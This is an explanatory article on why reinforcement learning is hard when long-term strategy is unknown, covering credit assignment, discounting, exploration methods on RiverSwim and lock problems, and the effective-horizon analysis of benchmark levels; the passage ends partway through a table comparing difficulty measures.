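# Why reinforcement learning is hard when immediate rewards are clear but the best long-term strategy is unknown

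## How a learning agent turns rewards into decisions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a number such as the points scored in a game or minus one for every minute a delivery runs late. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lists uses including board games, arcade games, circuit design, energy management and steering stratospheric balloons.

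In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer. A reinforcement-learning agent gets only a score for the action it took, and none for the actions it passed over. The score covers a single step, so it doesn't show whether a high-scoring action will lead to low scores over the next thousand steps.

### States, actions and policies

*Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, illustrates the process with a short run. The agent begins in state 65, where a state is a description of the agent's situation. It takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 and lands in state 15. There it takes action 1, loses 4 and returns to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but this time receives 5 and lands in state 44.

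The same action in the same state led to two different rewards and two different next states, so chance plays a part and one trial is weak evidence. The loss of 4 is harder to judge because it came with a return to state 65, where action 2 has earned rewards of 7 and then 5, so the loss may have been worth taking.

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), which gives the average reward for taking action a in state s, and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

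A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one game. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, where later rewards may count for less, and the horizon is the number of steps over which rewards count. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. The value of an action is the return it can expect after taking that action and then following the policy. Reward and value are easy to confuse, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a current textbook, lists this confusion first among its practical pitfalls.

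### When the best immediate reward is the best choice

In some problems, confusing immediate reward with long-term value does no harm. One example is the bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. An agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines, each of which pays 1 or 0 with its own fixed, unknown probability. Pulling a lever doesn't change the machines, so the agent faces the same choice on every turn. The model therefore has one state, and every action leads back to it. If the agent knew the probabilities, it could do no better than to pull the lever with the highest average payoff every time.

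Bandits are still difficult because the agent has to find out the probabilities. If the best machine fails on its first few pulls, an agent that always picks the machine that looks best may never try it again. The agent therefore has to use some pulls for exploration, meaning actions taken to learn what they lead to. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the longer the game lasts, the more harm an early wrong conclusion does and the more valuable exploration becomes.

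They describe the general problem as a network of bandits, in which each pull also determines which room of machines the agent enters next. The machine with the highest payoff in the current room may therefore not be the best choice in the long run.

### The Bellman equation

Take a pump that is either sound or worn, and an agent that decides each morning what to do with it.

| State | Action | Reward that day | State next day |
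|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Run at half speed | 2 | Sound |
| Sound | Run at full speed | 6 | Worn |
| Worn | Keep running | 1 | Worn |
| Worn | Overhaul | −1 | Sound |

Every reward is in the table, and so is every consequence. What is missing is the best policy. Richard Bellman, an American mathematician, gave the condition it has to meet in the 1950s:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

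Here V(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces a reward for each step it is delayed. The value of a state is the reward for the best action there plus the discounted average value of the possible next states, weighted by their probability.

The equation is awkward to use because V appears on both sides. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent has only ever kept worn pumps running. A worn pump is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Running a sound pump at full speed is worth 6 + 0.9 × 10 = 15, while running it at half speed forever is worth 20. The agent therefore prefers half speed, which is the right choice as long as it keeps worn pumps running.

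If the agent learns to overhaul a worn pump and then run it at half speed, a worn pump is worth −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17. This raises the value of full speed to 6 + 0.9 × 17 = 21.3, which is more than the 20 from half speed. The best policy is to alternate full speed with overhauls, which makes a sound pump worth about 26.8.

Running at full speed always gave a reward of 6 and wore out the pump, but its value went from 15 to 26.8 because of a choice the agent makes a day later, in a different state. The central difficulty is that the agent observes rewards but has to estimate values, and the value of an action depends on later choices that it may not yet have learned to make. An agent that handles worn pumps badly also has good reason to avoid wearing them out, so it gets little practice at handling them.

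When R and T are known and there are few states, a computer can solve the equation by starting from arbitrary values and repeatedly applying the right-hand side to every state until the values settle. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the work per sweep, or pass over all the states, grows in the worst case with the square of the number of states. The rules of backgammon are fully known, but the game has about 10²⁰ positions, so no computer can run even one sweep.

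### What discounting does to a distant reward

A small change in the discount factor can greatly change how much distant rewards count. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰ of its weight, or about 37%. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps only about 0.004%, so it would have to be about 23,000 times as large as an immediate reward to count equally. At a discount factor of 0.999, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight.

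One can read the discount factor as an interest rate or as the chance of surviving another step (at 0.99, the agent has a 1% chance of stopping at each step). It is also mathematically convenient because it keeps the sum of an endless stream of rewards finite. Instead of discounting, an agent can count rewards over a fixed number of steps and ignore the rest, or maximise the average reward per step over the very long run, which gives no weight to early rewards.

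The choice among these measures of long-term reward can change which action is best. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with three opening actions, which lead to steady rewards of 2, 10 or 11 per step after a wait. The larger rewards start later. Over five steps, the stream of 2 is best, with a total of 6, because the others have not yet begun. At a discount factor of 0.9, the stream of 10 is slightly better than the stream of 11, with 59.0 against 58.5, while the stream of 2 is worth 16.2. Lowering the discount factor to 0.2 makes the stream of 2 best again. The stream of 11 has the highest average reward.

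A short-sighted policy is therefore sometimes optimal for the problem as specified. With a discount factor below 0.4, the best policy for the pump is to run it at full capacity once and never overhaul it. Discounting can also make it optimal to let a fishery collapse.

Raising the discount factor γ towards 1 gives distant rewards more weight, but it also makes the problem harder to solve. If no value changed by more than ε in the last of the repeated sweeps described above, acting on those values falls short of the best possible return by at most 2εγ/(1 − γ). When ε is 0.01, this bound is 0.18 for a factor of 0.9, about 2 for 0.99 and about 20 for 0.999. An agent that gives distant rewards more weight therefore needs much more accurate estimates of them. The number of sweeps can also grow steeply.

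### Two ways of learning

Most agents do not have the table. They learn from the steps they take, and they do it in two basic ways.

Temporal-difference learning corrects an estimate with the next estimate. After each step the agent compares its old estimate with the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has reached, and it moves the old number part of the way towards the new one:

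new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × next estimate − old estimate)

The step size α is a small fraction. Suppose the pump's agent values an overhaul at 0, never having tried one, and a sound pump at 20. When it tries an overhaul, the reward is −1 and the pump is sound again, so the target is −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17. With α at 0.1, the estimate for overhauling moves from 0 to 1.7. The estimate correctly rises despite the negative reward, because the target includes the value of a sound pump. But the agent's estimate for leaving the pump worn is still 10, and if nothing else changes, it will need nine overhauls in total before its estimate for overhauling is higher.

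One-step temporal-difference (TD) learning updates its estimates at every step, without waiting for the episode to end, but a reward can take many episodes to affect the estimates for much earlier states. In a corridor of 100 states with a single reward at the far end and all estimates starting at zero, the first successful run changes the estimate for the last state only. The next run reaches one state further back, and the estimate at the entrance does not change until the hundredth. A variant called TD(λ) speeds this up by spreading each correction over the states the agent has recently visited. Kaelbling and colleagues also note that the method is guaranteed to reach the right values only if the policy stays fixed while the agent learns. An agent that is improving its policy keeps changing it, so the values it is trying to estimate change too.

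Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent plays an episode, compares the return with its recent average, and makes the actions it took more likely if the return was above average and less likely if it was below. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B with equal probability and its average return is 10. It picks A and gets a return of 12. In the usual form of the update, each action has a numerical preference, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that preference. With a step size of 0.1, the surplus of 2 raises the preference for A by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and lowers the preference for B by the same amount. This raises the probability of A from 50% to about 55%. A return of 8 would have lowered it to about 45%.

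This method needs no estimate of any state's value, though many modern methods add one to make the comparison less noisy. It learns more slowly when episodes are long. If the episode had 1,000 actions, the surplus of 2 would make all 1,000 more likely, including the mistakes. Over enough episodes, the mistakes also turn up in bad runs and the errors cancel, but the number of episodes needed grows with the number of actions that share one score. Reinforcing success can also lead to the wrong choice. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an older rule from mathematical psychology that raises an action's probability whenever it succeeds and otherwise changes nothing. The rule always ends up choosing a single action permanently, and with some probability that action is the wrong one. Smaller steps make this rarer but slow down learning.

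### The credit assignment problem

The question of which actions deserve credit is nearly as old as machine learning. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he described in 1959, scored a position directly, scored it again by looking several moves ahead, and used the difference to correct its scoring formula. This let it learn at each move, since playing a whole game for every correction was impractical. The method is a recognisable ancestor of temporal-difference learning.

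Two years later, Minsky (1961) named the problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asking of a won game, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" One could divide the credit equally, but he thought this worked only where the decisions contribute more or less independently, and that such systems were correspondingly weak. As a warning, he described a program by Richard Friedberg that tried to write other programs, each 64 instructions long. When one of them worked, the system credited its instructions individually. It solved some very simple problems, but took roughly a thousand times as long as pure chance would have. An instruction is useful only in combination with others, so Minsky concluded that credit has to go to groups of instructions that do a job together.

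Richard Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, addressed the part of the problem that concerns time and studied agents that learn a policy and value estimates at the same time. The question is still open forty years later. Pignatelli and colleagues collect half a dozen recent restatements of it and find that researchers agree informally on what credit means but have not settled on a mathematical definition.

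### Sparse, delayed and deceptive rewards

Rewards can make learning hard in three ways, which often occur together but call for different remedies.

A sparse reward is zero on almost every step. For example, an agent trying to open a lock with a six-digit code might enter one digit per step and receive 1 for the full correct code and 0 for anything else. Random typing opens the lock about once in a million episodes. Until then, every return is 0, and so are the average and all estimates. Neither of the update rules above changes anything, so the agent learns nothing.

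A delayed reward arrives many steps after the action that earned it. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small maze in which the agent has two actions in every state, but only the first action determines whether it reaches the square with a reward of 1. An agent that moves at random gets the reward in half its episodes, so the difficulty is not finding the reward but learning that only the first action mattered. If the maze took 50 steps to cross, a policy-gradient update after a success would reinforce all 50 actions, even though 49 of them had no effect on the outcome.

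A deceptive reward is one whose pursuit leads an agent away from the best policy. Suppose that turning left at a fork gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Turning right gives no immediate reward but leads through nine more junctions to a reward of 100. At each junction, one of the two turns ends the episode with no reward. An agent that still turns at random gets through all nine junctions about once in 512 attempts, so going right is worth about 0.2 to it, while going left is worth 1. The agent therefore learns to go left, even though its estimates are accurate. Going right would be worth more if the agent chose correctly about 60% of the time at each junction, but it can practise the junctions only by going right, which every update makes less likely. Exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for trying what is unfamiliar, are one attempt to solve this problem.

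## A six-state river: a small reward nearby hides a large one far away

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, compared learning algorithms on a toy problem called RiverSwim. An agent swims in a river with six positions, numbered from 1 at the downstream end to 6 at the upstream end. It starts at 1 or 2, and at every step it swims with or against the current. Swimming downstream always works, and at position 1 it earns 5 per step. Swimming upstream usually fails, and it earns nothing until the agent reaches position 6, where it can earn 10,000.

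| Position | Action | Moves up | Stays | Moves down | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Downstream | – | 100% | – | 5 |
| 2 to 6 | Downstream | – | – | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | Upstream | 30% | 70% | – | 0 |
| 2 to 5 | Upstream | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0 |
| 6 | Upstream | – | 30% | 70% | 10,000 if it stays |

*The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) gives the same 30% and 10% for the middle of the river. The probabilities at the two ends fit the travel times in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023). An agent that always swims upstream takes about 22 steps from the bottom to the top, and about 752 to slip all the way back.

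An agent that always swims downstream earns 25,000 in a run of 5,000 steps. One that always swims upstream spends about 22% of its time at the top and earns 10,000 on 30% of those steps, for an average of 669 per step, or about 3.33 million per run. With Strehl and Littman's discount factor of 0.95, the value of position 1 is 100 for the first policy and about 6,140 for the second. The best policy is simple, but an agent has no evidence that it earns more until it reaches the top.

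### How a learner settles at the bottom

The most common exploration rule is ε-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, and otherwise it picks an action at random.

Suppose such an agent starts at position 1 with all estimates at zero and learns by temporal differences with a step size of 0.1. It swims downstream and earns 5, so its estimate for that action rises to 0.5. It then swims upstream and earns nothing. If it stays at position 1, the target is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 and the upstream estimate rises to about 0.05. If it reaches position 2, where all estimates are still zero, the upstream estimate stays at zero. Downstream now has the higher estimate, and keeps it until the agent has earned something at the top.

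With more experience, the two estimates approach 100 for swimming downstream and 93.6 for swimming one stroke upstream and then returning to the bottom. As in the earlier fork with a deceptive reward, both estimates are accurate for how the agent behaves. Another million steps would only make them more precise, because an agent that prefers the bottom collects nearly all its data there.

The random actions are supposed to prevent this. With ε at 0.1, the agent swims upstream on 5% of its steps and advances on 30% of those, which is 1.5% of all steps. On nearly all other steps it moves back down or stays at the bottom. It takes about 1.1 billion steps on average to first reach position 6, and each additional position would multiply that time by about 64. Raising ε to 0.3 cuts the average to 3.4 million steps. Swimming purely at random takes only about 2,300 steps, but it earns about 3 per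 step, less than staying at the bottom.

Szita and Lőrincz note that ε-greedy learners find the best policy eventually, since they keep trying every path. But the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states.

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2018) measured the effect in *Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation*. They ran Sarsa, a temporal-difference method, with ε-greedy exploration, trying 100 step sizes and 15 values of ε. With the best settings, it earned an average of 24,770 in 5,000 steps, 230 less than an agent that never swims upstream. An agent would lose about that much through 35 wasted strokes.

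Better estimation doesn't solve the problem either. Strehl and Littman report that a learner that builds a full model of the river still fails to learn quickly if it explores by the ε-greedy rule. The problem also arises when the reward ratio is far smaller than 2,000 to one. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses rewards of 0.1 and 1, and reports that agents often still settle on always moving left, towards the smaller reward.

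### A lock with twenty steps

A two-button variant of the earlier six-digit lock shows how large the search can become. At each of 20 steps, one button is right. A wrong press ends the attempt with no reward, and 20 right presses in a row earn a reward of 1. Random pressing succeeds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰), as it did with the six-digit lock. With 30 steps, it would succeed about once in a billion.

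A small reward for the wrong button makes this much worse. If the wrong button looks better to the agent at all 20 steps, an ε-greedy agent with ε at 0.1 presses the right one 5% of the time at each step, so it opens the lock about once in 10²⁶ attempts. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes a task of this kind called DeepSea, in which an agent earns a little by diving left but reaches the large reward only by diving right every time.

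Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove how bad the worst case is for deterministic problems, meaning those in which chance plays no part. They count the steps an algorithm needs for at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. Let A be the number of actions and T the number of steps in an episode. One algorithm can solve every such problem within

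T × ⌈Aᵀ/2⌉ steps,

where the brackets mean rounding up. And for every algorithm there is some problem that takes at least T × (⌈Aᵀ/2⌉ − 1) steps. With two actions and 20 steps, both bounds are about 10.5 million.

The proof uses a problem in which exactly one sequence of actions earns a reward. An algorithm may have to try half of all Aᵀ sequences to have an even chance of finding the rewarded one. Common benchmark tasks are usually far easier.

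The theorem covers every possible algorithm, yet a good one can open the two-button lock in at most 21 attempts because the agent can tell at once which press was wrong. In the theorem's worst case, a wrong press looks just like a right one until the end, so a failed sequence rules out only itself. Every partial sequence then counts as a separate state, and 20 steps with two buttons make about a million of them, compared with 20 states in the two-button lock. An agent can avoid the exponential search if there are few states, it can recognise them, and it uses what it has already seen to decide what to try next.

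### Optimism

One way to do this is to treat every untried action as excellent until a test shows otherwise. On the lock, the agent starts by rating both buttons at step 1 as excellent. If it presses the left one and fails, it records that left at step 1 is worth nothing, and on the next attempt it presses right. This takes it to step 2, where it again rates both buttons as excellent. Each failure rules out one button at one step, so the lock opens after at most 20 failures.

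The same reasoning works for any deterministic problem. The agent's model is exact for actions the agent has tried and overestimates the value of the rest. At the start of each episode, the agent computes the best plan under this model.

- If the plan includes an untried action, the agent learns something new.
- If the plan uses only tried actions, it earns exactly what the model predicts. Since the model never underrates any policy, no other policy can earn more, and the plan is optimal.

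With S states and A actions in each, there are S × A state-action pairs to test, and each episode of T steps tests at least one new pair. The search therefore takes at most about S × A × T steps, which is the bound Laidlaw and colleagues give for an optimistic algorithm called R-MAX. For the 20-step lock, the bound is 20 × 2 × 20 = 800 steps, compared with 10.5 million in the worst case. For a 30-step lock, it is 1,800 steps, compared with 16 billion.

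One test isn't enough in the river, because a stroke upstream fails to advance the agent 70% of the time. R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, therefore uses the results of an action only after trying it a fixed number of times. Until then, the action leads in its model to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. Afterwards, the model uses the observed frequencies of the action's outcomes.

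Strehl and Littman got the best results in RiverSwim when R-MAX tried each action 16 times at each position. The chance that 16 strokes upstream from a middle position all fail to advance is 0.3%, compared with 24% for four strokes. Once R-MAX has tested both actions at position 1, its model contains a reward of 5 per step for staying and a route to position 2, where the untested actions still look excellent. It therefore swims to position 2, tests both actions there, and continues up the river in the same way. The river has 12 combinations of position and action, so testing each one 16 times takes 192 tries.

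Upper-confidence methods lower their optimism gradually. They score an action by the top of the range that the data still allow. Strehl and Littman's version, called MBIE-EB, adds a bonus to the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s, a, s′) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) + β/√n(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s. R̂ and T̂ are the average reward and the transition frequencies observed so far, n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried the action, and β sets the size of the bonus. The best setting of β for RiverSwim is 4,000, which makes the bonus 4,000 after one try, 1,000 after 16 and 40 after 10,000. Because the bonus is part of the equation, a large bonus at position 6 also raises the estimates for swimming upstream at positions 1 to 5. This gives the agent a reason to make many upstream strokes in a row, which occasional random actions don't.

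Szita and Lőrincz compared such methods over 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. Their own method, OIM, updates its model after every try. The totals for the two fixed policies are calculated from the probabilities above, and the Sarsa result is from Machado and colleagues.

| Agent | Average total reward in 5,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Always downstream | 25,000 |
| Sarsa with ε-greedy exploration | 24,770 |
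| R-MAX | 3,014,000 |
| MBIE-EB | 3,093,000 |
| OIM | 3,201,000 |
| Always upstream | 3,330,000 |

The researchers tuned every learner to this problem, so an agent facing an unfamiliar river would probably do somewhat worse. Sarsa still did poorly after tuning, while the optimistic methods earned at least 90% of what an agent that knew the river from the start could earn.

The theoretical guarantees are much weaker than these results. Strehl and Littman prove that the number of steps on which MBIE-EB acts badly grows at most in proportion to S²A/(1 − γ)⁶, multiplied by a factor for the required accuracy and some logarithms. For RiverSwim, S²A/(1 − γ)⁶ alone is about 4.6 billion. In the experiment, MBIE-EB lost about as much reward as optimal swimming earns in 360 steps.

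A harder test called SixArms shows the weakness of trying every action a fixed number of times. The agent chooses among six slot machines, which win with probabilities from 1 down to 0.01 and lead to rewards from 50 up to 6,000, with the rarest win leading to the largest reward. R-MAX did best with six tries per action, but six tries miss a one-in-a-hundred win 94% of the time. More tries would find that win more often, but R-MAX would also waste tries on the poor machines. R-MAX earned 2.8 million, while MBIE-EB, which can drop a poor machine early and keep testing a promising one, earned 9.5 million.

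### Posterior sampling

An agent can also explore by guessing what the whole environment is like and acting on the guess. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analysed a method that goes back to a 1933 idea for choosing between uncertain options. The agent starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible environments. Each episode then has four steps:

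1. Draw one environment at random from the current distribution.
2. Work out the best policy for that environment.
3. Follow this policy for the whole episode.
4. Update the distribution with what happened.

On the lock, the agent draws a complete combination that fits everything it has seen so far. If its prior is that exactly one button is right at each step, it guesses about half of the steps correctly on its first attempt and needs about 11 attempts on average.

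The agent stays uncertain about position 6 until it has been there, so some of the environments it draws have a large reward there. When it draws one of these, it swims upstream for the whole episode. An ε-greedy agent chooses its exploratory moves separately at each step, so it usually undoes a move upstream on the next step.

Osband and colleagues compared posterior sampling with UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm, by their regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start. Over 10,000 steps of RiverSwim in episodes of 20 steps, the regret was 69 for posterior sampling and 1,260 for UCRL2. Without resets it was 106 against 3,640. (These figures use smaller rewards than the original river, so they don't compare with the totals above.)

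Their explanation is that UCRL2 sets a separate upper limit for each uncertain quantity and then assumes the best about all of them at once. If each of the river's 12 position-action pairs independently had a 5% chance of being as good as its limit, the chance of all 12 being that good would be about 2 in 10¹⁶, yet UCRL2 keeps investigating rivers this unlikely. An optimistic algorithm could consider the uncertainties jointly, but *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) points to a conflict between using data efficiently in this way and keeping the computation manageable.

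Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that posterior sampling in its plain form has the best possible guarantee, which had been unclear for years. Over K episodes of H steps, its expected regret grows as √(SAH³K), ignoring logarithms and a term that matters only early on. No algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. At this rate, quadrupling the number of episodes doubles the total regret and halves the average regret per episode.

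The result holds for any prior, but only on average over the environments that are possible under that prior. It does not cover an agent whose prior rules out a large reward upstream. Goo and Hong also assume that the agent can draw from the exact distribution, which may be hard.

### What these methods need

R-MAX has a weakness similar to that of a bad prior, because it must be given the largest possible reward in advance. If that maximum were set to 5, R-MAX would stop exploring once it had learned that position 1 gives a reward of 5 every time. If the maximum were set far too high, R-MAX could spend a long time testing actions that an agent with a more realistic maximum would drop.

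All of these methods also require few enough states for the agent to revisit each one and count what happens. An agent can easily test each action 16 times in six positions, but not in the 10²⁰ positions of backgammon. With that many positions, nearly everything is untried and looks equally good, so optimism doesn't help the agent choose what to explore. Agents that learn to play large video games estimate how unfamiliar a situation is instead of counting.

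The last requirement is that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In the river, it can drift from the top to the bottom in five steps. On the lock, it can try again after every failed attempt. By contrast, Strehl and Littman describe an extreme case in which the first action sends the agent permanently into either a rich world or a poor one. Their guarantee compares the agent with the best policy from its current state, so an agent that lands in the poor world and then acts perfectly there counts as near-optimal.

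This standard allows for some early mistakes because they are inevitable in an unknown environment. The guarantee limits how often the agent acts badly, but not how much harm a single mistake can do. Optimism adds to the danger because the agent seeks out untried actions, and in a fishery one of those could be a catch that destroys the stock.

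## 155 benchmark levels solved exactly: which long tasks are hard

Lengthening the two-button lock makes it far harder to open by random pressing, but only moderately harder for an optimistic agent. The effect of length on difficulty therefore depends on how the agent explores.

### Does length alone make a task hard?

Jiang and Agarwal (2018) noted in *Open Problem* that researchers regard long-horizon problems as very hard, yet the best theoretical guarantees of the time barely depended on the horizon. Jiang and Agarwal suspected that technical assumptions were hiding the difficulty.

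One such assumption limited the size of rewards. Without a limit, longer tasks have larger returns, which alone makes them harder to learn to a given accuracy. Most theorists limited each reward to 1/T in an episode of T steps, which excludes tasks like the lock, where one step gives a reward of 1 and the others give none. Jiang and Agarwal proposed limiting only the total reward per episode to 1. They conjectured that the number of episodes an agent needs would then have to grow as some power of T, even with a fixed number of states and actions.

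Wang and colleagues disproved the conjecture in 2020 by showing that the number of episodes need grow no faster than the cube of log T, as Li, Wang and Yang (2021) recount in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 doubles log T, so this factor grows eightfold, whereas a factor proportional to T would grow a hundredfold. The proof reuses the data from one policy to judge others. The number of episodes needed to judge every policy on a list grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so the list can be very long. A reviewer for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, noted that the method uses fewer episodes but more computation.

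Li and colleagues then removed the dependence on T altogether. Their algorithm needs at most

(SA)^O(S) × log(1/δ)/ε⁵ episodes,

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, ε the permitted shortfall from the best return and δ the permitted chance of failure. The price is that S now appears in the exponent. If the unspecified constant there is 1, the first factor is about 3 million for the six-position river and 10³² for the 20-step lock. Li and colleagues also describe an earlier algorithm that keeps some logarithms of T but needs only about SA/ε² + S²A/ε episodes apart from them. For the river, with ε at 0.1, that is about 1,900.

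Episode length can matter so little because a longer episode also provides more data. If the rules stay the same throughout the episode, 6,000 steps in the river provide data from an average of 1,000 visits to each position. However, the results are measured in episodes, and a longer episode still takes more steps.

These guarantees hold only when there are few states and the agent chooses carefully what to explore. They do not contradict the exponential counts in the previous section, which came from random pressing, where the agent doesn't explore carefully, and from the worst case for all algorithms, which has many states.

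Many agents that learn to play video games with millions of states explore largely at random and often succeed, which fits neither picture.

### Tabulating the levels

To find out why, Laidlaw and colleagues built a dataset called BRIDGE. It contains 67 problems from Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (games with computer-generated levels) and 33 from MiniGrid (small grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors). For each one, their program tried every action in every state an agent could reach, and recorded the reward and the next state. With the complete table, they could calculate the best possible return exactly.

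They dropped any problem with more than 100 million states and cut episodes to between 10 and 200 steps to stay below that limit. In most of the Atari games, one step lasts half a second, so a 10-step problem covers five seconds of play. The same game cut to several lengths counts as several problems.

The researchers then trained two standard algorithms on each problem for 5 million steps. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a policy-gradient method, and DQN (deep Q-network) is a temporal-difference method with ε-greedy exploration. Both use neural networks, which can apply what they learn in one state to similar states. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 problems and DQN in 117.

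Surprisingly, the tables also showed that in 104 of the 155 problems, an agent can play optimally by always picking the action that would have the highest value if all its later actions were random.

| Best action for random later play | Problems | PPO found an optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | 104 | 80 (77%) |
| Not always optimal | 51 | 15 (29%) |

Part of this pattern comes from the design of the 33 MiniGrid levels, which all give a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal. An action has positive value under random play if the agent can still reach the goal afterward, because random play has some chance of getting there, and zero value otherwise. Ranking actions by these values therefore never puts a losing action above a winning one in these levels. Among the other 122 problems, the property holds in 71, or 58%, which is still a lot given how badly random play usually does.

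### Two small trees

Suppose an agent goes left or right at each of three steps, so the tree of choices has eight endings. In the first tree, going left three times earns 1 at the last step and every other route earns nothing. If the agent plays randomly after the first step, going left first earns the reward a quarter of the time and is worth 0.25, while going right first is worth 0. These values correctly rank left above right.

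The second tree is the same except that going right at the first step earns 0.75 immediately and nothing afterwards. Under random play, right is now worth 0.75 and left is still worth 0.25. This ranks right above left, which is wrong because an agent that goes left and continues correctly earns 1.

The agent can correct the ranking by trying every sequence of the first few actions and playing at random only after that. In the second tree, it has to search all three steps:

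| Steps searched | Best average after left | Best average after right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Right |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Right |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | Left |

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such a tree exists for every length, so in the worst case only a complete search gets the first step right. A larger distant reward shortens the search. In the earlier fork, the agent could take 1 immediately or go through nine junctions to a reward of 100. Searching four steps is enough, because the best four-step opening followed by random turns earns 100/64 on average, or about 1.6, which is more than the immediate 1.

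### GORP and the effective horizon

The researchers turned this idea into an algorithm called GORP, for "greedy over random policy". It builds up a plan one action at a time:

1. From the current state, list every sequence of k actions.
2. Play each sequence m times, finish every episode at random, and average the returns.
3. Take the sequence with the highest average and add its first action to the plan.
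4. Start again from the beginning, replay the plan so far, and repeat the procedure from the state it leads to.

Replaying works because the problems are deterministic. GORP has to choose T actions. For each one it plays Aᵏ sequences m times, in episodes of T steps, which makes T²Aᵏm steps in total. Writing m as a power of A turns this into

T² × Aᴴ, where H = k + log_A m.

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With three actions, a search depth of 1 and 81 random playouts per action, H is 1 + 4 = 5. A 50-step problem would then take 2,500 × 243, or about 600,000 steps, compared with about 10²⁵ in the worst case.

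A problem can have a long effective horizon because it needs a deep search or many playouts. The 20-step lock needs a search depth of only 1, since it has a single goal. But after a correct first press, random pressing opens it only once in 524,288 attempts on average, so it needs many playouts and its effective horizon is about 20 steps.

If the lock gave a reward of 1 for every correct press, a correct first press would lead to an average return of about 2 under random play, and a wrong one would lead to 0. By Laidlaw and colleagues' formula, about 260 playouts per action would be enough. That number would be the same if the lock gave all the rewards at the end of the attempt, because GORP compares whole returns. Delay alone therefore doesn't make the task harder for GORP, whereas a one-step temporal-difference learner has to pass the reward back one state at a time.

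Occasional rewards help too. Suppose wrong presses on a 20-step lock look just like right ones, but the lock gives a reward of 1 after every five steps if all presses so far were correct. GORP can try all 32 sequences of five presses at each step, which takes 12,800 steps. With a single reward at the end, the bound was 10.5 million. The researchers also show that some exponential growth in the number of steps is unavoidable. For every algorithm, there is a lock with rewards every five steps that takes at least 1,200 steps to solve.

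The BRIDGE tables list an upper bound on the effective horizon of each problem. The last column here follows from the formula above.

| Problem | Actions | Steps (T) | Search depth needed | Effective horizon, at most | Steps GORP needs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, empty 5×5 room | 3 | 100 | 1 | 1.6 | 58,000 |
| Skiing | 3 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 5.9 million |
| Freeway | 3 | 20 | 1 | 7.4 | 1.4 million |
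| Freeway | 3 | 70 | 1 | 9.1 | 110 million |
| Freeway | 3 | 100 | 39 | 55.4 | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Freeway | 3 | 200 | 3 | 30.3 | 10¹⁹ |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 18 | 15 | 1 | 8.2 | 4 trillion |

The bound for ten steps of Skiing is about a hundred times the bound for 100 steps in the empty room, and Freeway has a higher bound at 100 steps than at 200. Extending an episode can bring another reward within reach and change which early action is best, so difficulty does not necessarily rise smoothly with length. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play ranks the actions correctly but almost never reaches the reward, so an agent needs a vast number of playouts to learn the ranking. The same problem may explain many of the 24 levels where the property holds but PPO failed.

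### How well the measure predicts training

The researchers compared several measures of difficulty with the number of steps PPO took to find an optimal policy. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ranks the problems in the same order as PPO's step counts.

| Measure | Rank correlation with PPO's steps | Correct about whether PPO succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case count | 0.24 | 63% |
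| States × actions × steps (the R-MAX bound) | 0.26 | 67% |
| Search depth needed if later rewards are ignored | 0.69 | 75% |
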